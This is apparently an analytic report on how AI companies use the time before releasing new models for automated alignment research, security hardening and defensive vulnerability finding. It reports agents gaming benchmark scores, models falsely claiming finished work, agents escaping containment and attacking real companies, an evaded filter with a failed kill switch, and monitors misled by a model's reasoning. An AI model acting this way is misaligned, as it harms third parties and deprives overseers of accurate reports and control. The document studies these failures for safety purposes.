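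Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test their ideas, see a score and try again, as the agents could. The averages also make the agents' lead look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which means that this proposal closed roughly 60 to 70%.

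The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score would, on average, be about 13 points too high. The best of the human side's roughly four ideas per failure would be only about 5 points too high, so the agents would appear to win by about 8 points without having a better method. The 5-point error is only an illustration, but random error of any size would favour the side with more attempts.

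The hidden benchmark shows that the agents' methods worked, but it does not remove this problem, because Chen and colleagues used it to compare those methods with the untrained model, not with the human ideas. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can repair measurable faults, but much weaker evidence that they do so better than experts with the same chance to experiment.

The agents also exploited luck on purpose. An automated monitor, whose findings Opus 4.8 reviewed, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported method, though one reached the top three for its failure. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which often stated what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may be less open.

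Even so, agents are cheap enough to change how a safety team spends its time, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150 for the researchers. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, let the agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find.

### Research without a score

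In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in the August study, problems that had no automatic score. The problems were the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each paper then graded the agents' work as a reviewer for a leading AI conference would. One paper, co-written by AISI researchers, examined how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model's input data has drifted from its training data.

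Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented chips. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on data drift scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault without help, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days writing a paper that claimed no solution of the kind existed.

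AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for reasons that the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. These AI reviews might one day supply the missing score. But since both papers deserved rejection, this experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team reran the paper on data drift with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures, so their choice of model or software is less likely to explain the result.

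Anthropic's agents could recover from a poor idea because a low score soon exposed it. The agents in this experiment had to judge for themselves whether an idea was bad or the test was too weak, and did so poorly.

### Errors that people would miss

In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the papers were so bad that experts rejected them at once. More convincing mistakes would be harder to handle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if they are not trying to sabotage the research. The paper reports no experiment and does not estimate how likely this is.

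At some point, a company must decide whether its next model is scheming. It cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so it has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these show about the powerful model. People can make systematic errors in such judgements, and an agent that learns from their approval will learn those errors.

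Combining the evidence is also difficult, because many results can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and amount to a single result, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the probability is about 33%. A company that treats the results as independent could therefore be badly overconfident, even if every paper is correct given its assumptions.

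Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AI does the work:

- Training on people's approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss.
- AI agents make mistakes of a kind that human reviewers do not expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming test", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.
- Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so their results are more likely to be wrong together.
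- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have little time for each result.

Some current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily. In many sciences, later experiments correct errors that reviewers miss, but a company that wrongly trusts a dangerous model may discover its mistake only after the model has caused harm.

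Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such work. A company could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or it could split a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready. In the first, people can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can already judge the hard task. In the second, some parts still need difficult judgements, and existing methods do not handle evidence with shared weaknesses.

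Chen and colleagues answer that their own study avoids much of the danger because it uses a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to test whether a repair works. That is true of the repair itself, but somebody still has to decide whether the benchmarks cover the behaviour that matters. A model that passes every deception test might still deceive in a situation that nobody thought to test.

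### How often agents need help

Most everyday research falls between tasks with an automatic score and open questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's researchers use agents for such work. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company judged this by its own metrics.

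By mid-August, agents across OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Yet over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't show what share of all tasks agents can finish alone, because it covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged successful. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

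These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, and safety research may differ. They also do not measure the speed-up that the argument for spending a lead depends on. Three days of agent work do not equal three days of a researcher's work, and AI does not speed up the work people do to steer agents and check results.

### If capabilities research speeds up more

Alignment research may gain less from AI than capabilities research, the work of making models more able. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it and see within hours or days whether it has improved. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers lack such a direct signal. OpenAI says that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace with progress in capabilities.

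AI assistance can be harmful overall if it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose AI makes a company's capabilities research 4 times as fast and its safety research 1.5 times as fast. For each capability advance, the company does 1.5/4, or about 38%, of the safety work it did before. To restore the old balance, it would have to put 2.7 times as much effort into safety, or slow its capabilities research to 1.5 times the original pace.

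The main answer to the objection is that a company can choose whether to do safety or capabilities research. While it pauses development, its capabilities research stops, so even a modest speed-up in safety work is a gain. But its rivals keep advancing, and the unfavourable ratio still applies to them.

Anthropic also hopes that agents can find a weak-to-strong method that works in general, which it could then use to train agents on tasks that people cannot score reliably. The failure on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that this is still far off.

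The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because capabilities research has open-ended problems too. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did slightly worse on data drift, a general machine-learning question, than on personas, which is closer to alignment. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work of building leading models consists of open-ended questions and how much consists of raising a known score. If most of it is raising scores, AI will speed up capabilities much more than alignment. Anthropic's work on the ten failures suggests that a substantial part of alignment research would also speed up, but not the part needed to decide whether to trust a new model.

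### If the last months are too late

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, safety researcher Steven Byrnes warns against relying on safety work done shortly before or after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. He accepts that some safety work has to wait until then, since nobody can check the code of a system that does not exist. But he argues that researchers will be in a worse position then, partly because they will be short of time, as a less careful developer may be close behind. Working out new concepts and persuading others of them can take years, and hiring more people would not speed this up much.

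Researchers who can reproduce a failure may still not know how to correct it. Their attempted fix may only train the model to hide the problem, or they may find that the whole design is wrong when there is no time left to start again.

AI agents can partly make up for the shortage of time. Nine of them did 800 hours of work in five days, more than a company could have added by hiring people that week. But this worked because the agents could run many experiments in parallel and compare the scores. One reader of Byrnes's post argued that alignment mostly depends on insights that must come one after another. The results of Kirgis and colleagues fit that view, since their agents finished with no new idea and most of their model budget unspent.

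Another reader gave a reason to want the final period sooner. If AI does most research by then, the outcome depends on how much of that AI works on safety. With three leading companies, one focused on safety, the share might be a third. A few years later, with more companies that care less about safety, it might be an eighth. These numbers are guesses, and the argument assumes that agents can do the hard part of the work.

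Byrnes mainly criticises people who want to bring the final period forward or postpone work until it arrives. A developer can use its new models for safety research without doing either, but his argument does affect how it should prepare. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good tests, and people can build and check many such tests before the model exists. A company that starts building them only when the new model is ready will use part of the time before release for work it could have done earlier.

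### What the pre-release interval adds

For problems that can be scored automatically, the time before release is long compared with the time the work takes. The April experiment took five days, so the 105 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would have been enough for 21 such experiments in a row, at a total cost of about $378,000. A company could run many more in parallel, so it would run out of problems with trustworthy scores long before the release.

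A company still has its model after release, so most of this research can continue. Access before release lets the research start earlier, but outsiders can't help during that time. Anthropic has published the software behind its August study, but others can use it only with models they have access to. Outsiders can't always do this research after release either. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

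An unreleased model would be especially useful if it were a much better researcher than the public ones, but neither Anthropic study tested whether one was. The studies used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which were both public when the results appeared. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for seven weeks when the company published the April experiment, but the agents in that experiment ran on the older model.

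The closest published evidence in these studies comes from a further test by Chen and colleagues, in which the model being fixed was unreleased. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures at once in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training examples, not invent training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint's alignment score in Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

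If the result holds up, a company could do a useful first round of alignment training in under three days. But 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it is probably somewhat too high. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it corrected, scoring 156 to that model's 158 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The researchers published the result after Opus 4.8 was released and do not say whether they did the work before then.

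OpenAI was still preparing its Astra model for release between 20 July and 6 August. It reports that during this period, most of the computing power in its reinforcement-learning experiments (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. This was an emergency response to OpenAI's recent discovery that its agents had compromised its research systems. The company does not report what the tests found or claim that Astra did the research.

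Restricting a model does not by itself free resources for safety work. On 7 August OpenAI placed tighter security restrictions on Astra, and over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so total use barely changed. As far as its account shows, OpenAI had not told its teams to use the spare capacity for safety research.

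## Using the interval to secure the model and the company

Hardening means fixing faults in a model, its safeguards and the company's own security before wider use. Most alignment research can continue after a release, but a fault still present then reaches every user at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs in 2026 to do this work. OpenAI began after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

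### Three targets

A developer can work on the model's own behaviour, the safeguards around the model, and the company's security. Behaviour is what the model does when nothing stops it. Safeguards are the systems that watch the model and block it, such as the classifiers on Fable 5 or a monitor that tracks an agent's actions. Company security covers the networks on which models train and run, and must now prevent both theft of the weights and escape by the models.

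A company can't start fixing a model's behaviour until the model is at least partly trained, but a different model can do the work, as when Sonnet 5 repaired an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. For testing safeguards and company security, the new model is most useful as an attacker. A barrier that stops an older model may not stop a stronger one, and the company wants to find such weaknesses before others do.

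| Target | Work that needs the new model | Work that only needs time |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Testing it, tracing its faults, retraining it | Writing test scenarios, removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour |
| The safeguards | Trying to get past the filters and monitors | Building an off switch, arranging for staff to answer alerts |
| The company's security | Attacking the company's own systems | Isolating computers, replacing outside software, fixing known flaws |

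Nothing in the last column has to wait for the new model.

### Models that test their developer's systems

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes the clearest documented case. OpenAI had rebuilt the environment where it trains and evaluates new models so that it had no live connection to the internet. Before resuming frontier training, it used its strongest models to attack that environment. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer to keep a program contained), new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

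Such a test can prove that a hole exists, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Suppose an environment has 20 holes and the agents have an independent 80% chance of finding each one. On average they miss four, and the chance that they find all 20 is about 1%. A misaligned model might also hide some of its discoveries. OpenAI therefore needs further barriers to contain a model that gets through the first ones. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* describes the aim as ensuring that a model that compromises one workload does not thereby gain access to anything outside its own environment.

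OpenAI also recommends letting agents write security fixes, because human staff can't keep up with attackers who use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI suggested that defenders try openly available models for this as well as the strongest ones, so some of this work doesn't require an unreleased model.

Anthropic has used Claude to search for past misbehaviour by Claude. In July 2026 it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. That search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found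 the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to read 9.2 million of them. But a model reviewing transcripts from related models may excuse their behavior, and the first scan could find only cases that left signs of internet access.

### Auditing, diagnosing, rewinding and retrying

Finding a fault in the model's behaviour is useful only if the company can correct it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a procedure for correcting such faults in AI with roughly the abilities of a human expert. It assumes that researchers won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a training method will work, but that they can catch the failures and try again.

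1. The company starts with a pretrained model and trains it into a helpful and honest assistant.
2. At several points during this training, staff audit the model with many methods at once. They provoke it with difficult scenarios, for example, and examine its internal computations.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause. They read the training logs and data, run the same test on earlier checkpoints, and do small experiments to check their explanation.
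4. They go back to a point before the problem arose, change the training and continue from there.
5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing, or change the plan if the same failure keeps coming back.
6. Once the model is in use, inside the company or outside, they keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 3.

The reason to diagnose a fault and rewind the training is that more training on top of the fault may remove only the symptom that the audit happened to catch. The correction itself can be simple, such as a new scoring rule for one training task or the removal of a batch of badly labelled data. Retraining can be expensive, though, since each rewind may discard much of a training run. In one modest example, Anthropic's tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to its usual training partly corrected it.

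Anthropic expects about half a dozen good tests to be enough, though it does not expect any single one to be reliable, because a dangerous model would have to pass all of them. If each of six tests caught 60% of dangerous models and their failures were unrelated, 0.4% of such models would pass all six. If the tests tended to miss the same models, up to 40% could pass.

Repeating the cycle also makes a pass less convincing. Let *p* be the share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model, and *m* the chance that such a model passes every test. If the tests never reject an aligned model, the probability that a model which passes is misaligned is

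$$P = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

*P* is about 9% if *p* is 50% and *m* is 10%, but about 66% if *p* is 95%. The company doesn't know *p*, but a series of failures is evidence that it is high. Five rejections in a row are about 25 times as likely if *p* is 95% as if it is 50%. A model that passes on the sixth attempt therefore deserves less trust than one that passes on the first.

The value of *m* can also rise, because each round of changes favours models that the tests miss. Anthropic thinks a company with excellent and varied tests might run the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could end badly. Sonnet 5's repair of the Opus 4.8 checkpoint relied on a single audit throughout, which is the situation Anthropic warns about.

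To check the tests, Anthropic proposes that one group of researchers deliberately build a misaligned model that can pass all of them. If the group succeeds, the company learns what to improve. It learns less if the group fails, because the group will have tried only some of the many ways a model can be misaligned. Anthropic expects the approach to weaken once models reason much better than people, because they might then evade the tests in ways no human tester would think of.

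### What Anthropic's audits missed

The four intrusions tested this approach on real models. An outside partner had built the hacking exercises, which Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and secret information to find. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests.

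| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Unnamed internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |

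In July Anthropic described the three cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had trusted what Claude wrote too much. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model grew more willing to admit possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence left no doubt. They also showed separate copies the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

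Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder forms of both faults and described them in earlier system cards, but it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It also missed the warning from the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January 2026 but which Anthropic found only in August, when that model had been public for months.

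Anthropic also failed to find a single cause when it examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. Biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. Without a known cause, the company can't tell how far back to rewind or what to change. Training with more alignment exercises did reduce biased reasoning on a held-out test, which may explain why newer models do better.

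A defender of the bumpers approach could reply that better tests would have caught the fault. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. So the fault was easy to detect once somebody knew which situation to create. This supports Anthropic's view that misalignment can be detected, but it also means that an audit can miss faults that appear only in situations its writers didn't think of.

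The safeguards did better than the audits. Anthropic checked which of its systems would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. But a newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The model's explanation had misled Anthropic's staff in much the same way in July, so this monitor was not independent of the staff's first judgement.

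Afterwards, Anthropic added the new scenarios to its pre-release tests, expanded its monitoring, hardened the environments in which it trains and evaluates models, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It also gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, and it plans to regularly publish what it learns about model behaviour.

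In the simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs, which is well below 80% but still substantial. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the figure may be weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

### What OpenAI did with its delays

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. During the pause OpenAI hardened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned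 training run stayed on hold longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was first using smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

These measures also delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks, according to an OpenAI spokesperson in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI wanted more monitoring because it had noticed the Hugging Face attack only a week afterwards. In one of its hacking evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that increase came from the extra weeks, and a model that refuses more often may also turn away people doing legitimate security work.

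The August work did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September a research model in training got past a filter on internet address lookups, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it used the pause for safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

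On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI now thinks developers should have this kind of documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

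*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, gives more detail. Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to write training data or to grade other models. It needs this record when it rewinds a model, because going back to an earlier checkpoint does not remove a fault that the model has already passed on to others.

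OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the rules to research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models in research train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, its work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

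A fast switch helps only once somebody notices the problem, which took OpenAI a week in July. The automatic stop removes this delay for internet access, but not for harm that a model does inside the company. The second stage is harder because OpenAI's staff then use the model for ordinary work, and it can reach the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

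OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will get access to some unreleased models and test whether they could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

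### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's first long delay was before the general release of Mythos-class models. According to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended it in October as a four-month wait, which slightly rounds up the 105 days between first internal use and the launch of Fable 5. In August, Anthropic instead halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it improved monitoring and isolation, according to its post of 31 August.

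On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which some news reports confused with one another. The passage on the six-week delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), concerns only the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a six-week delay to the latest model's release.

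Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and it limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Neither measure has a stated length. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay, and the six weeks apply only to training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported no extension as of 3 December, but Amodei has left open the possibility of one if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

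The training delay comes before the next model exists, so that model can't help with the work. In the terms used here, Anthropic is spending some of its lead, and the pre-release interval has not begun. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* lists what the company is doing in the meantime:

- It is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, after dozens who had moved earlier.
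- It has set up restricted computing environments that make its most sensitive weights harder to steal.
- It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is replacing outside software with its own and reviewing its training data to improve alignment.

A hundred people working for six weeks provide about 140 person-months of work. Anthropic could have moved them without delaying the training run, but the run would then have started before they finished. The delay also slows progress less than its length suggests, because smaller-scale research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, and he thinks his model slightly underestimates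 the effect.

He expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, a rule the company calls an experiment. Work on alignment and security can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more and more AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. No other measure described here reserves the first days of the interval for safety work.

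techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. It also points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, to protect the weights better. That earlier disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have employee-like access at Anthropic and could in principle check.

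The 14-day rule would be harder for them to judge, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and some work improves both safety and capabilities. Training agents to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes them safer and also better at building the next model.

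## Using the interval to fix other people's software

Even after a company secures its own systems, everyone else still uses browsers, operating systems and web servers full of undiscovered flaws. A new model can find many of them, and attackers will eventually have a model that can do the same. Defensive preparation means finding and fixing these flaws before then.

### The head-start condition

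A security flaw becomes dangerous when somebody writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in or take control. In early 2026 AI was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities*, the model was much less effective at exploiting flaws, which favoured defenders.

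Mythos Preview took away that advantage because it could write the exploits too. Two people with the same model can run the same search on the same program, and one can repair what the other attacks. Defenders who get the model first have to finish four steps while they are ahead:

1. They find a flaw.
2. They check that it is real and report it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software.
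3. The maintainers write, test and publish a patch.
4. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

Let *H* be the head start, meaning the time from the defenders' first use of the model until attackers have equal tools. The work protects people from a given flaw only if

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{patch}} + t_{\text{install}} < H$$

The head start can be longer than the developer's competitive lead if strong safeguards keep attackers from using rivals' public models for attacks. Theft of a model's weights could make the head start much shorter.

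Publishing a patch can also end the head start on that flaw early. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and break into machines that haven't updated. OpenAI expects even less capable models may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret under an embargo until a patch is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes are less useful because AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw before the patch is released.

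### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did the first part of this work itself. In the few weeks before it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, its staff used Mythos Preview to search for flaws that the software's developers did not know about, and found thousands.

One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Maintainers had patched all of these by the day of the announcement. If the search began when staff first got the model on 24 February, the first three steps took at most 42 days.

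For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Once a patch is out, Anthropic can reveal the details, and anyone can check that they match the hash.

The programme then brought in outside defenders. Eleven other organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations to help maintainers cope with the extra work.

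Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

The figures for repairs are much smaller. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, analysed the data Anthropic had published by 2 November.

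| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers and waiting for a fix | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the distinct flaws in the ledger, and 0.6% of everything Anthropic says the project found. The true number of fixes may be higher, because partners who repair their own products don't necessarily record it in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic also added 4,613 of the entries after Garrity's previous count in September, so maintainers have had less time to fix those. But even if all 217 fixes were for the 2,736 older entries, they would cover only about 8% of them.

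Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. That figure may come from counting only the 419 withdrawn reports in the ledger as mistakes, which would make 94.3% of the entries genuine. If the 1,654 duplicates also count against Anthropic, the figure falls to 72%. A duplicate describes a real flaw, but someone still has to spend time recognising that it has already been reported.

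### How long the head start was

In June Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

Epoch AI's hacking index supports a similar date. If Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in April, other leading models should reach its level around November 2026, though the uncertainty in that estimate allows any date from July 2026 to May 2027. Models that anyone can download, and whose safeguards an attacker can remove, usually trail the leading ones, so attackers who depend on them would have to wait longer.

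But the first rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already been public for almost six weeks when Anthropic made its estimate. It had matched Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack. Anthropic was estimating when many companies would have such models, so GPT-5.5's release doesn't contradict the estimate. Still, a defender who needs to be safe from the first capable attacker should plan for less than six months.

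### OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for security professionals it has vetted. Its Red tier allows advanced work such as simulated attacks, while its Blue tier is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

OpenAI had also used its models on other people's software before releasing them. After training GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI used it to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found two flaws that an attacker could combine to get past one of V8's protections. Google patched one of them in mid-July (The Hacker News, 2026), before OpenAI launched the model in August.

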